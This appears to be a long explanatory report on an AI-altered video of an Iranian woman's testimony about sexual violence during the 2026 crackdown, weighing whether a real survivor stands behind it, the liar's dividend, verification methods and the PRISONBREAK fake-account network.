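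AI-made testimony is ethically easier to defend when it presents a living witness rather than a dead one, provided that she exists. She can refuse to take part, correct the script, withdraw, or answer questions in private. Nobody can question a dead person, which is a serious problem when a video is used to influence a decision. *A Dead Man's AI Doppelgänger Spoke in Court* (Prada, 2026) reports on an Arizona case in which judges found it fundamentally unfair that an AI likeness of a dead victim had addressed the court, and threw out the sentence. Objections to inventing a dead person's words do not apply when a woman has recorded her own testimony.

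A person in captivity may still be able to choose their own words. Yavuz and Vermeulen, in *Generative artificial intelligence for human rights*, give the example of the Pakistani politician Imran Khan, who used deepfake technology to deliver speeches while in prison. Such a video can carry the speaker's message without his being present, as long as he decided on its content. Whether Maral decided on the content of her video is a better test of it than any general objection to artificial faces.

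### The backers of Hearing Their Voices

The three organisers of the Geneva launch may not have been equal partners. The concept note calls UNITAR, the Kigali Genocide Memorial and the company co-organisers, while the UN's event page lists UNITAR as the organiser and the other two as its partners. The invitation names two individual hosts, Mlamdovsky Somech and Tatiana Kotlyarenko, a human trafficking expert who was also due to moderate the panel. The JC reported that Kotlyarenko was involved in the initiative, so the discussion did not have an independent chair.

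One of the speakers, Yorke Rhodes III, was director of traceability at Microsoft, a co-sponsor, but he had also co-founded another co-sponsor, the NYU Ethical Tech CoLab. Neither the concept note nor WoPAI's later account describes what Microsoft contributed or credits it with helping to make the videos. ElevenLabs had a more practical role, providing free voice software. Other sponsors included Save Ukraine and We are NOT Weapons of War, an organisation that campaigns against sexual violence in conflict.

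The range of conflicts counts in the company's favour. Before the launch, the founder told The JC that she wanted to preserve survivors' words whether they came from Syria, Sudan or Ethiopia, which suggests that her interest extends well beyond Iran. Kayhan Life's list of the countries covered includes Israel but not the Palestinian territories, which critics could fairly cite as a sign of political selection. Such selection would affect which survivors the public hears from, but it would not make any of them fictional.

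Some of the backers have long experience with survivors, and their reputations would suffer if the testimonies turned out to be invented. Their involvement is modest evidence that the project as a whole works with real people. But it falls well short of verification, which would require someone independent to examine the original recording and the consent record, and preferably speak to the witness. The concept note lists the event's goals as raising awareness, building partnerships and demonstrating responsible uses of AI. It does not give UNITAR or the memorial a role in checking testimony. A sponsor can support those goals without seeing an unedited interview, and a company can supply voice software without knowing whose voice goes into it.

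SIMA Studios gives a more specific assurance about consent but does not explain how it knows this. Its text about the project includes, apparently by mistake, a synopsis of an unrelated film about a police boot camp in Copenhagen, so the text may not have been checked closely.

The Geneva backers gave their support in December 2025, before the events Maral describes, so it is hard to rely on in her case. None of them is on record as having vouched for her since. Iran House has vouched for her, but it released the video jointly with the company.

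## The view that synthetic presentation harms real victims' cases

On 24 April 2026, two days after The Canary's article, Mahsa Alimardani argued that AI can make true accounts of abuse in Iran harder to believe. She works at WITNESS, an organisation that defends video and photographs as evidence of human rights abuses. In July she developed the argument in an article with Afsaneh Rigot, founder of the De|Center, a digital human rights organisation. Neither article discusses Generative AI for Good, so applying the argument to the company is an inference that Alimardani and Rigot might not accept.

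Critics worry that when people publicise real abuses using AI-made pictures, retouched photographs or unchecked claims, the abuses start to look invented once someone exposes the picture or claim. Alimardani calls such material propaganda rather than disinformation, because the events behind it are real. She writes that "real human rights cases, propagandized this way, look fabricated". She blames the Iranian state, its opponents abroad and the American government, and she thinks people can do this harm without intending it. On that view, even a company that sincerely wanted to help Iranian women could make them harder to believe.

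### The collage of eight women

Alimardani's main example is the collage of eight softly lit portraits that Trump shared on 21 April. Eyal Yakoby had posted the portraits on X the day before, without names, claiming that Iran was about to hang the women. The White House repeated Trump's message on X, and the State Department translated it for its Persian-language Instagram account. On 22 April Trump announced that Iran had called off the executions at his request, and that four of the women would go free and the other four would serve a month in prison. According to Alimardani, those numbers did not come from any human rights organisation, court filing or reporter.

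By then a viral post was mocking Trump for pleading on behalf of "8 AI-generated women". The Oslo group Iran Human Rights confirmed for Payne's *Trump Truth Social Post Does NOT Show '8 AI-Generated Women' Facing Execution* (2026) that all eight were real, and described each woman's case. The table combines the group's account with Alimardani's research and two later reports, Paternoster's *What do we know about the viral claims of Iranian protesters* (2026) for Euronews and Rezaei's *Who Are the Eight Iranian Women Trump Referenced Regarding Their Death Sentences?* (2026) for the news site IranWire.

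| Woman | Reported situation in late April 2026 | Disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Bita Hemmati | Under a death sentence from a Tehran revolutionary court | Whether the Supreme Court would uphold it |
| Mahboubeh Shabani, 33 | In prison in Mashhad, accused of carrying wounded protesters on her motorcycle; the reported charge can bring the death penalty | One rights group could not confirm how serious the charges were |
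| Diana Taherabadi, 16 | In a juvenile facility, after a threat of a death sentence | Any verdict |
| Ghazal Ghalandari | Arrested in Yasuj, with little news since | Her age (16 or over 18) and whether she was still in custody |
| Golnaz Naraghi, a doctor | On bail | IranWire could not confirm her release |
| Venus Hosseininejad, 28 | On bail, after state television broadcast a confession | IranWire could not confirm her release |
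| Panah Movahedi, 24 | Missing since the protests of 9 January | Whether the state had detained her |
| Ensieh Nejati | Arrested in Darab on 10 January | IranWire could not confirm the arrest |

These reports describe a 16-year-old girl threatened with a death sentence and a woman missing for more than three months, but none of them supports the claim that Iran was about to hang eight women. Alimardani thinks the women's true stories were powerful enough without exaggeration. She also told Jeong, in *The Iranian women Trump ‘saved’ from execution are simultaneously real and AI-manipulated*, that the identities of Movahedi and Nejati were still unverified.

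The portraits caused a separate problem. Snopes' *Did Trump stop executions of 8 women in Iran?* was less certain than Alimardani that they were retouched photographs of the prisoners. The founder of Iran Human Rights told Snopes that four of the portraits appeared to come from original photographs, though his organisation had not authenticated them. Snopes could not establish whether AI had altered any of the eight, and thought the picture identified as Naraghi probably showed someone else. If so, using the wrong person's picture was a worse error than retouching, and could easily have happened without AI.

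Even light retouching can make a real picture look fake. A news agency report in Al-Monitor (2026) describes an enhanced photograph of an American pilot who had parachuted into Kuwait. He appeared to have only four fingers on each hand, and detection software found the invisible watermark that Google's AI tools leave. Anyone who noticed either sign could reasonably have concluded that the whole scene was invented.

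### How Iran answered

The Iranian judiciary's news agency, Mizan, said Trump had "fallen for" false claims by anti-Iran groups, as Chiacu and Nichols report in *Trump says eight Iranian women won’t be executed, Iran disputes entire account* (2026). According to Paternoster, Mizan also said none of the women had been sentenced to death, but Hemmati had.

A later, more careful statement from the judiciary said that none of the eight had a "final" sentence that would lead to execution. Rezaei explains that a death sentence in Iran becomes final only when the Supreme Court confirms it. The statement was therefore accurate about Hemmati, but left out that a lower court had condemned her to death.

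According to Rezaei, the judiciary also acknowledged that all eight had been in custody. That should have raised questions about Movahedi, whose family had searched for her and found no record of her among the arrested, the injured or the dead. But Trump had claimed that all eight were about to be hanged, which was much easier for the judiciary to answer because it could deny this without explaining what had happened to Movahedi.

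Iran's embassy in South Africa mocked Trump, writing "Hurray, Trump saved 8 AI-generated people," according to TRT World's *Iran rejects Trump’s remarks on halted executions of eight women*. It captioned its AI-generated grid of women with the claim that "eight other Iranian girls" would be executed the next day. The embassy applied the platform's AI label, so it was not trying to pass the women off as real. The joke worked only if viewers saw no difference between retouched photographs of prisoners and pictures of nonexistent women.

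One Iranian embassy joked that the women in Trump's post were AI creations. But according to The Mary Sue, Iran's embassy in Sierra Leone wrote that four of them had been free for weeks and that the rest were awaiting trial, which implied that the women were real.

Alimardani wrote that within a week the women's cases had become harder to defend. Hemmati's case does not clearly support this. By 22 May the Supreme Court had overturned her and her husband's death sentences and ordered a retrial, according to Hengaw's *Iran’s Supreme Court overturns death sentences of Bita Hemmati* (2026). Iran Human Rights' *Bita Hemati* records no new verdict. Trump's attention may have helped her, hurt her or made no difference. The court's reasons are not public, and one case would be weak evidence even if they were.

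### How the liar's dividend works

The liar's dividend is the advantage a wrongdoer gains when the existence of fakes lets real evidence be dismissed as fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron described it in 2018. It typically develops like this:

1. Convincing fakes become common, and the public learns about them.
2. Someone who dislikes a piece of genuine evidence says that AI made it. This takes seconds and requires no proof.
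3. Investigators look for the original file, the place and other witnesses, which can take days.
4. Meanwhile many people make up their minds, and some of them never see the correction.

The denial does not have to convince everyone. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), on war crimes trials, gives the example of a military commander who is confronted with a recording of an unlawful order and says that somebody cloned his voice. He can gain from this claim even if the judges eventually reject it. Alimardani and Rigot similarly argue that a lie needs only to "create an interval of doubt" to affect public opinion.

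Their main Iranian example is a photograph of graves for the children killed at the school in Minab. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted it on 3 March, and some opposition accounts in the diaspora immediately called it AI-generated. According to Alt News, another user said that a picture of the same burial site came from Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. Later checks confirmed the photograph was authentic. In this case the Iranian government's opponents, some of whom may have sincerely believed what they wrote, denied evidence of an American strike, and this harmed the bereaved families.

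Fakes about Minab were also circulating. Full Fact found that a widely shared picture of the burial was made with AI, which the account behind the earliest copy acknowledged. Alimardani told PolitiFact that Iran's government had also "illustrated real deaths with fabricated imagery", and that the discovery of those fakes helped people deny the bombing. This part of her argument is the most relevant to the company, because the AI pictures depicted a real event and still made it easier to deny.

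Iran's judiciary has exploited an exposed fake in the same way. Earlier in 2026, the opposition broadcaster Iran International shared an AI-generated video that supposedly showed political prisoners on their way to a military base to serve as human shields. Alimardani writes that the judiciary correctly identified the video as fake, then used it to dismiss evidence about Iran's prisons more generally as enemy psychological warfare. This supports her position more strongly than the collage does, because the government used one actual fake to justify a blanket denial.

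### Would the argument apply to Maral?

Maral's video differs from those cases because the company says that it used AI, so the judiciary has no hidden forgery to expose. The prisoner video and many of the Minab pictures did their damage when viewers who had taken them for real recordings learned that they were artificial.

But disclosure does not establish that the witness is real. In Alimardani's view, a retouched photograph still has some connection to a "verifiable life". A wholly synthetic face has none, so in Maral's case any such connection would have to come from her voice and words.

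Even people who show their own faces can struggle to prove that they exist. Alimardani and Rigot describe Saeed Ismail, a displaced young man in Gaza who was raising money online for food. Bluesky users decided he was AI-generated because the embroidered text on his blanket was garbled, and he spent hours arguing that he was real. Ismail could answer under his own name, but Maral would be in danger if she did the same.

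The politics around a video can also make people doubt it. In May 2025 a video showed Palestinians cheering as they waited for food at a site run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, which Israel and the United States backed. Many viewers called the video AI-generated. The forensic expert Hany Farid found no sign that it was, though Alimardani and Rigot consider it deceptive in suggesting that Palestinians welcomed the foundation. People who distrust an Israeli company during a war with Iran may well doubt a genuine survivor's testimony too.

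Some of that doubt has already spread from one case to another. Quds News Network used the collage to introduce its claim that the company's witnesses are imaginary. Iranian officials, however, do not appear to have cited Maral's video to discredit other survivors. For now, harm to those survivors is plausible but undocumented.

### The case for letting survivors use a synthetic face

A rule against synthetic faces could also do harm, by silencing some survivors while gaining little credibility for the rest. Some might agree to speak only if viewers could see a face but not recognise it, and without that option their accounts might never become public. Kayhan Life called Maral's testimony one of the first public survivor accounts from the January crackdown, which suggests that few women had felt able to speak. The Iranian government would probably deny undisguised testimony as well. It had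 already played down Hemmati's death sentence, even though human rights groups had published her name and identified the court that sentenced her.

The treatment of photographs from Tehran supports this reply. On 1 March Erfan Kouchari photographed victims of a strike on Niloofar Square for a state-affiliated news outlet. A user on X called the pictures AI-generated and posted "heatmaps", coloured overlays that supposedly marked the evidence. For *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (2026), anlen and Alimardani consulted two specialists, one of whom believed the heatmaps were themselves AI-made. Kouchari published his originals beside the edited versions, but wrote that even the raw photographs would not persuade his accusers. A second photographer had recorded the same scene seconds later from another position. The accusation spread even though neither man had disguised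 anyone. Kouchari's heavy editing may have made it easier to believe, which gives some support to Alimardani's argument.

Research on Sudan also suggests that whether people believe a recording depends more on their political loyalties than on how it was made. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on an AI-generated recording of Sudan's army chief, which an Israeli news presenter had shared as real. Only 10.3% of the comments mentioned the use of AI. Commenters mostly judged the recording by who had posted it and whether it suited their own politics. If viewers respond to Maral the same way, the company's nationality will probably reduce her credibility more than her synthetic face will. But the recording was a fake, so the study doesn't show how much credibility a genuine witness loses when AI changes her appearance.

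The reply is weaker where it assumes that survivors must either use a synthetic face or stay silent. Ghazal Marzban, a transgender woman in Evin Prison, wrote a letter under her own name alleging rape at an intelligence ministry detention facility, according to HRANA's *Supreme Court Upholds Death Sentence Against Arghavan Fallahi*. Few people could take that risk, but others could testify anonymously, in writing or on video with their faces blurred.

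Written statements and silhouettes with a voice would not end the suspicion either, because AI can generate those too, and any anonymous account can be accused of having no real person behind it. The accusation is more tempting when the face is synthetic, because part of the video really is artificial. Research is needed to determine whether that disadvantage outweighs the sympathy a face may win for the survivor, who has the most at stake.

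### What the researchers propose

Neither article calls for a ban on synthetic faces. Alimardani and Rigot defend anonymity for people who document violence, and they put witnesses' safety first. They recommend apps such as ProofMode and Tella, which let people record and encrypt evidence while controlling the identifying data attached to it. They also want messaging tools that work during internet shutdowns, and archives copied to several places so that nobody can destroy the whole record.

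Their other main proposal is provenance, a record of where a piece of media came from and how it was changed. Cameras and editing software would create the record automatically, and platforms would have to preserve it instead of stripping it out on upload. anlen and Alimardani suggest that photo agencies could start by requiring such records. Kouchari's critics could have used one to see what he had edited. Provenance records might also teach viewers that AI editing does not by itself make a picture false.

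Alimardani asks for more fact-checkers and better moderation during wars, because detection software alone is unreliable. She cites the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions and has recommended labelling AI material consistently in a crisis, but she doubts Meta will follow through. WITNESS adds that labels should explain how something was made without weakening trust in authentic evidence. It also runs a rapid response force that helps journalists and human rights defenders check disputed media, according to Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* (2025).

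For a video like Maral's, a provenance record could show that a camera filmed someone on a particular date and that software later replaced her face. It would not show who she was or whether her account was true. The record would also need careful handling, since any details of time, place or device in it could help Iran's security services find her.

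## Whether a real survivor stands behind the testimony

Arguments about Maral's video tend to run four questions together:

1. Does Maral exist, meaning that a particular Iranian woman gave the project an account of her own detention?
2. Did she say the words in the video, and did the editing and any translation keep their meaning?
3. Is what she said true?
4. Did viewers learn what AI had changed?

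These questions can have different answers. A real woman could have given an interview that an editor then cut misleadingly. She could have said every word and still be mistaken about who her attackers were. Her account could be accurate even if viewers wrongly believed they were seeing her real face.

### What detection software could find

AI-detection software would presumably flag Maral's face, and the company would agree that it is synthetic. That result would not show whether the testimony came from a real survivor, because the face would be synthetic whether an engineer replaced a survivor's features in a recording or a scriptwriter invented Maral. An unaltered face would not show this either, because an actress could read a script without AI.

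Testing the voice would be more useful. If a forensic examiner found it was synthetic, Kayhan Life's report that the organisers kept Maral's real voice would be wrong, and it would be reasonable to doubt other claims too. Even so, a real woman might have spoken the words before software changed the sound. A finding that the voice was human would rule out speech made entirely by machine, but the speaker could still be a performer.

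An examiner might not get a clear answer. Sam Gregory, the head of WITNESS, told a panel in July 2025 about three disputed audio recordings handled by the group's rapid response force. Two proved to be real, including one that a politician had dismissed as AI. The third was a walkie-talkie conversation in which a military leader called for the bombing of civilians, and WITNESS's experts could not prove it real or fake. According to Digital Watch, Gregory said that proof is harder to get when the speakers aren't using English and when the data used to train detection tools includes few people like them. Maral presumably spoke Persian, and outsiders have only a version that the company has edited and processed.

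### Whose voice it is

Published descriptions of the voices seem to contradict each other, but most of them are about the project in general and not about Maral.

| Source | Subject | Description of the voice |
|---|---|---|
| The JC, before the Geneva launch | The project | Synthetic voices translate testimony into English |
| ElevenLabs, December 2025 | The project | "anonymized AI-generated voices" |
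| Kayhan Life, March 2026 | Maral's video | Her "real voice" |
| JNS, March 2026 | Maral's video | No description; AI altered her face |
| The company, as quoted by The Canary and Johnstone, April 2026 | The project | Survivors testify "in their real voice" |
| Mlamdovsky Somech at the Ynet conference, April 2026 | The project | "sometimes the voice is real" |

Only Kayhan Life has made a statement about Maral's own voice, and its reporters probably got it from the organisers. The company's general claim that survivors speak in their real voice is too broad, since its founder and its voice supplier both say some of the voices are synthetic. There may also be two versions of Maral's video, one with her own voice in Persian and one with an English voice-over. The company could clarify this in a sentence without putting her at any risk.

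Whether the voice is Maral's own also matters for her safety. ElevenLabs says that AI voices are meant to remove "the risk of recognition". Relatives, neighbours or interrogators might recognise Maral's voice even if they had never seen the face on screen. If the voice is hers, the disguise hides only part of what could identify her, and somebody should have explained this to her before she agreed. If the voice is synthetic, she is safer, but outsiders hear nothing that came directly from her.

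A third possibility is that the videos used voice conversion software, which changes how a speaker sounds but keeps her timing, pauses and intonation. ElevenLabs' statement that the voices "retain tone, clarity, and emotional weight" could describe this. Someone might loosely call the result a real voice because a real person's delivery controls it, but most viewers would take the phrase to mean that they were hearing the woman herself.

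### Two reports of one recording

The reports by Kayhan Life and JNS appear to draw on the same testimony. Both mention a group of seven or eight and a week of assaults. Kayhan Life quotes the attackers as calling the women "war booty" and telling one of them that she was "lawful", while JNS has "spoils of war" and "halal", a term for what Islam permits. Two translators could easily have produced both versions from the same Persian sentences. The agreement doesn't corroborate the account, because it shows only that the testimony stayed much the same between its release and the event in New York, which would be equally true of a script.

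Some of the differences seem to come from paraphrasing. In Kayhan Life's version, the men moved detainees into a room in groups of seven or eight, while JNS writes that Maral was arrested with "seven or eight other women".

The dates could have diverged in the same way, since JNS may have been dating the start of the uprising when it wrote "late December 2025". Still, anyone testing the account would need the right date, because the violence changed so much within two weeks. The UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026) cites a human rights organisation's report of at least 28 deaths between 31 December and 3 January. It then describes a much deadlier phase that began after the government cut off the internet and telephones on the evening of 8 January. Maral recalls that "the gunfire was very intense", which fits the later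 phase better but does not exclude the earlier one. A city and an exact date would let researchers compare her account with other evidence of shooting. Neither outlet gives these details, perhaps because they could help the authorities identify her.

The Arabic in Maral's account is harder to explain if, as she came to believe, the attackers belonged to the Fatemiyoun, a militia that Iran's Revolutionary Guards recruited from Afghans to fight in Syria. Most of its members speak Dari, a form of Persian that Maral would have understood. She may have encountered several groups of men, heard religious phrases in Arabic, or met fighters who had picked up the language in Syria. JNS leaves out the Arabic but describes the militiamen as Iranian, which is also puzzling.

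The UN mission's account of the forces on the streets on 8 January lists police special units, the Revolutionary Guards, the Basij militia and plainclothes agents. It does not mention foreign fighters, but it describes protest sites, not places of detention.

This problem bears more on the account's accuracy than on whether Maral exists. Kayhan Life separates what she heard at the time from what she concluded later, and a truthful witness can recognise the language and still misidentify the militia. A careful interviewer would have asked why she thought of the Fatemiyoun and whether anyone had suggested the name to her. Iran has been expelling Afghans, and a false report that Afghan men raped Iranian women could increase hostility towards those who remain.

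There would be stronger grounds for doubting the video's authenticity if, for example, the subtitles did not match the Persian, the same woman gave incompatible accounts in two releases, or passages had been copied from someone else's published testimony. None of the company's accusers has reported anything of this kind.

According to Kayhan Life, the organisers said Maral's account describes "systematic" sexual violence. That claim goes beyond her account. One woman can describe what happened to her and to those around her, but showing that the violence was systematic would require evidence from many people and places.

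### Evidence from the 2022 protests

Independent investigators had documented rape by Iranian forces well before the company released Maral's video. In September 2022 Jina Mahsa Amini, a young woman arrested for allegedly breaking Iran's headscarf rules, died in custody, and protests spread across the country. The UN Human Rights Council set up a fact-finding mission that November. The mission's first report, published in March 2024, found that many of the state's violations amounted to crimes against humanity, including "rape and other forms of sexual violence", as quoted by the Arab newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

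A year later the mission had collected more than 38,000 items of evidence and interviewed 287 victims and witnesses. It told the Council that this evidence strengthened its earlier findings, including the finding on rape, according to *FFM and SR on the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) by GCHRAGD, a Geneva human rights centre. These totals also cover killings, torture and unfair trials, so not all 287 people described sexual violence.

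The mission's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", which investigators meet when they have enough reliable information for a sensible person to conclude that something happened. This is less than a criminal conviction requires, but much stricter than requiring only that an allegation sound credible before publishing it.

Amnesty International's 2023 report on sexual violence documented the cases of 45 survivors, 16 of whom had been raped. The survivors included men and children as well as women. Amnesty and the UN mission investigated separately but may have spoken to some of the same people, so their findings may not be fully independent.

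In September 2026, Amnesty concluded that the 2022 crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, including rape, and said that the suppression of protests in 2026 bore the "same hallmarks" on an even wider scale, according to Agence France-Presse's *Amnesty says Iran committed 'crimes against humanity' in crackdown on 2022 protests* (2026). That comparison covers the crackdown as a whole and does not by itself establish how often Iranian forces raped detainees in 2026.

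### Evidence from the January 2026 crackdown

Evidence of sexual violence in the later crackdown is thinner. On 20 February, a group of UN human rights experts expressed serious concern about the mistreatment of detainees, "particularly the heightened risk of gender-based violence" (Center for Human Rights in Iran, *UN Experts Demand Iran Reveal Fate of Detainees, Halt Executions*, 2026). Their statement was a warning, not a finding that particular assaults had taken place.

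The fact-finding mission was also cautious. In its UN Human Rights Council paper of 13 March, four days after Maral's video came out, it wrote that allegations had emerged of gender-based violence by security forces against protesters, including children. Its footnotes show how little evidence it had. The mission cited one of its own interviews for allegations of torture, but for gender-based violence it cited an article that the Kurdistan Human Rights Network published on 6 January, before the worst of the killing. The mission had conducted over 400 interviews by then, but they also covered the June war, executions and discrimination against women.

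By September the mission had spoken to 73 witnesses for its new report, studied satellite images and video, and examined 75 documents from the Iranian government. Its chair, Sara Hossain, told the Council that security and intelligence forces had tortured detainees, according to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). The mission concluded that many of the violations were crimes against humanity. The UN news service's summary, Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), lists murder, imprisonment, torture and "other inhumane acts".

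That summary does not mention rape, although the mission's list for the 2022 protests did. The omission is weak evidence that no rape occurred, because a short news summary can leave out a finding and investigators may treat rape as a form of torture. Hossain also said that the findings captured only part of what had happened, and that fear of reprisals had kept more victims and witnesses from coming forward. Survivors of sexual violence have more reasons than most victims to stay silent.

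JNS called Maral's account "one of many" describing torture and repeated gang rape in custody, but it did not say where the others came from. Kayhan Life wrote that hers was among the first public accounts. Both descriptions could be true if most survivors had spoken only in private or to human rights organisations.

An account like Maral's is plausible. Iranian forces raped detainees in 2022 and, as Hossain told the Council, there has been no accountability since. One human rights organisation put arrests at over 50,000 by the end of February 2026, and the judiciary said it had referred 10,538 people for prosecution. It would be surprising if none of the detainees had suffered sexual violence.

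But the account's resemblance to known abuses doesn't confirm it, because the findings about 2022 are public and anyone inventing an Iranian victim would have reason to make her story match them. It would be much stronger evidence if Maral had mentioned something unpublished when she made her recording, such as the layout of a building or a guard's nickname, and a second source had later confirmed it. The men who spoke Arabic could be such a detail if another former detainee described them without having heard Maral's account.

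### Checking a witness without exposing her

The UN mission has a workable way of protecting witnesses while showing readers what evidence it has. It withholds names, dates and places that could identify people, but it gives each interview a file number and cites that number in its footnotes. Readers can see, for example, that the mission relied on interview 008411 alone for the allegation that security forces in Karaj shot at the bodies of injured protesters, and that it had three interviews about killings in the surrounding province of Alborz. A court that later took up either allegation would know which files to ask for.

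Readers still have to trust the mission, but they know what standard it applies and can see that it does not work for one side of the war. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime through indiscriminate attacks, including the missile strikes on the school in Minab. People who distrust an Israeli company might believe investigators with that record.

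Outsiders could check Maral's testimony in several ways, and each would answer a different part of the dispute.

| Check | What it could establish | Published information about Maral |
|---|---|---|
| Consent record | What she agreed to, and when | A general statement that all survivors gave informed consent |
| Unaltered original | Whether a woman said these words, and what the editors cut | None about who holds it |
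| Independent interview | Whether she exists and stands by the video | None |
| Medical records, detention records and other detainees | Whether parts of her account are true | None |
| Provenance data | When a camera recorded her, and what software changed afterwards | None |

**Consent.** Maral could have consented on camera, in her own language, without signing a paper with her name on it. A good record of her consent would list each intended use, including the press release and the showing at the Dinah Project's event, and show that somebody considered her state of mind. She says in the video that she was suicidal after her release, and the company published her account about two months after the crackdown. She may well have been able to decide for herself, and speaking may have helped her. Sharon Zagagi-Pinhas, a co-founder of the Dinah Project, told JNS that her group tries not to push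 survivors into testifying "before they are ready". The organisers should be able to explain how they judged that Maral was ready.

A trusted third party could hold the unaltered original recording, or examine it on the company's premises without taking a copy. A Persian speaker would compare it with the published version, look at the cuts, and note whether the interviewer had suggested answers to Maral. The examiner could then report the findings without describing her.

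The company could also publish a hash of the original file now. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file's contents. Changing even one frame would produce a different hash, and nobody could reconstruct the woman's face from the string. If an examiner got the same hash from the file a year later, the public would know that nobody had altered it since then. The hash would not show whether the company had staged the recording, so somebody would still have to speak to the witness.

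An independent interviewer could find out whether Maral exists and gave this testimony by confirming her identity, asking how and when she made the recording, and showing her the finished film. She would not need to describe the assaults again. Only an investigation into whether her account is true would have to return to those events, and she might prefer to leave that to the UN mission or a court. Her location need not prevent an interview, since the mission has interviewed people both inside Iran and abroad, in person or remotely.

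The interviewer should also ask how the recording reached the company. If Maral was in Iran at the time, the answer has to be consistent with the internet shutdowns there in January and again from 28 February. Someone could have sent the file between the shutdowns or carried it across a border, and the people who handled it should be able to explain what happened.

Missing records would be weak evidence that no real survivor exists. A woman whom armed men held for a week at an unofficial site may have no document of her detention. Security forces beat and arrested wounded protesters in hospitals, which discouraged others from seeking treatment, and families often could not find out where their relatives were. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026), the government answered only 12 of the mission's 44 requests for information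 and did not supply the medical and judicial records that the mission wanted.

Relatives may also have sent messages while searching for her, or a doctor or therapist may have seen her afterwards. The women detained with her could provide the best evidence, if they are alive and willing to talk. An investigator would have to interview them separately, without telling any of them what another had said, to keep their accounts independent.

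Gregory wants provenance tools to show which parts of a piece of media came from people and which from AI, while protecting privacy. In Maral's case, an examiner could review the full record in private and publish only the list of changes, without revealing the location or device.

Each of these checks would let more people know who Maral is. She would be entitled to refuse, and a refusal would leave her testimony unverified without showing that it was false. The Carnegie Endowment describes how, after an earlier strike, doubts about AI meant that victims had to prove that the deaths and their grief were real. As far as possible, the company should provide the proof rather than the woman in the video, because the company decided to publish it.

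The video's two public partners do not appear to have done this checking. The Dinah Project told JNS that it does not collect evidence directly but analyses information about 7 October that others have already verified. JNS does not report that the project examined Maral's account before showing her video. Azadeh Afsahi of Iran House presumably knows more, but the statement Kayhan Life quotes from her is about the silence and fear Iranian women face when they seek justice. It does not explain how Iran House came to know Maral or what it did to confirm her story.

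### The Murad Code

The Murad Code sets minimum standards for people who gather or use information about systematic and conflict-related sexual violence. It is named after Nadia Murad, a Yazidi woman who survived captivity under Islamic State and won the 2018 Nobel Peace Prize. The Institute for International Criminal Investigations, which trains investigators, leads the project. Because it covers using testimony as well as collecting it, the code is relevant to a film-maker who receives an interview from somebody else.

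The code asks people to consider whether a new interview would add anything before they approach a survivor. It allows her to reconsider her consent, and requires them to plan for her safety and keep her information confidential. These rules don't test whether an account is true, so an interviewer could follow all of them and still record an honest mistake. But anyone who follows them will have assessed the risks, recorded the survivor's consent and decided how to store the material, and a third party can examine that work later. Producing a convincing set of such records for a woman who did not exist would be difficult, though not impossible.

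In the acknowledgements for its own guide to survivors' views, on the Murad Code website, the institute thanks survivors who withdrew during the work and others whom the team could not reach for the final consultations. It evidently let participants withdraw and consulted participants again before publishing. The company could say whether Maral had the same chance to withdraw, and whether she saw the finished film, without revealing anything about her.

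The company's documented safeguards are Maral's pseudonym, her synthetic face and a general assurance about consent from SIMA Studios. ElevenLabs, the supplier, says its technology "is designed to preserve meaning, not alter it", but this statement of intent does not show that anyone compared a translation with the original. Mlamdovsky Somech told Kayhan Life that AI gives survivors "a safe, anonymous platform".

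Press reports and the partners' statements do not mention the Murad Code, the interviewers' qualifications, psychological support or a right to withdraw. The company may have all of these in place without advertising them. If it has a written procedure for interviewing survivors, it could publish the procedure without endangering Maral, because it would apply to everyone in the project.

### What viewers needed to know

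Kayhan Life and JNS reported that AI had changed Maral's face, and their wording may have influenced what readers believed about her. JNS wrote that her face was "digitally altered", which implies that there was a real face to alter. Quds News Network captioned a still from a company video as an "AI-generated deepfake", which could suggest to many readers that no real person was behind it. Either phrase might fit the same synthetic face, and neither outlet had published evidence of who was behind it.

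A better notice would cover the face, the voice, the words and the added footage separately, and would distinguish what the makers changed from what someone checked. If the company's account is right, it might read: "A survivor recorded this testimony in Persian. AI replaced her face. The voice is hers. No independent body has confirmed her identity or her account." Campaigners might be uncomfortable with the last sentence, but it would protect the company from the charge of claiming more than it had shown.

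The position of the notice also matters, because a clip from the middle of a film omits a notice shown in the opening seconds but would usually keep a caption that stays on screen throughout. Abier's X post, which IBTimes UK embedded, contained only a clip from one of the company's videos. No published report describes such a caption in Maral's video, or what the audience in New York heard about her face before the screening.

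## Whether the case is connected to PRISONBREAK or the Israeli state

No published evidence connects Generative AI for Good with PRISONBREAK, the covert network that urged Iranians to revolt during the June 2025 war. The company has worked with an Israeli ministry and with an association of military intelligence veterans, but nothing published shows that either ordered or paid for Maral's video. Many readers saw the two stories together in April 2026, when IBTimes UK covered both in one article, though the research on PRISONBREAK was already six months old.

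### The network

*We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Scott and colleagues, 2025), a Citizen Lab report published on 2 October, identified more than 50 fake X profiles that were inciting Iranians against their government. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, a co-author, had found the first 37 with his team. The profiles posted at the same hours, repeated the same strings of hashtags, and used pictures that were stolen or hid the face. The researchers write that all the accounts date from 2023, but their list of 53 gives February 2025 for one of them. The accounts published about 99.5% of their posts from January 2025 onward.

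The accounts' posting patterns suggested a team working in an office. At least three-quarters of the posts came from X's desktop version, while most people use X on a phone. Activity rose at about 9.30 in the morning, Tehran time, and declined after 6.30 in the evening. About half of the accounts appeared to have registered with the same email domain, which the researchers could see only in part and could not identify. The researchers concluded with high confidence that somebody was coordinating the accounts and that the people portrayed did not exist.

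Only some of the network's fakes were deepfakes. On 13 June, the first day of the war, it shared at least nine posts with images or clips of supposed unrest, such as burning military vehicles, which the researchers could not verify. Two days later it told Iranians to withdraw their money, and at least two of its clips of queues at banks showed signs of AI. From 20 to 22 June it urged people to shout "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies at eight each evening, a form of protest that Iranians had used before. For one video of this protest, the operators apparently laid the sound from a Voice of America clip over other pictures. They also forged BBC Persian reports, including one about officials fleeing the country.

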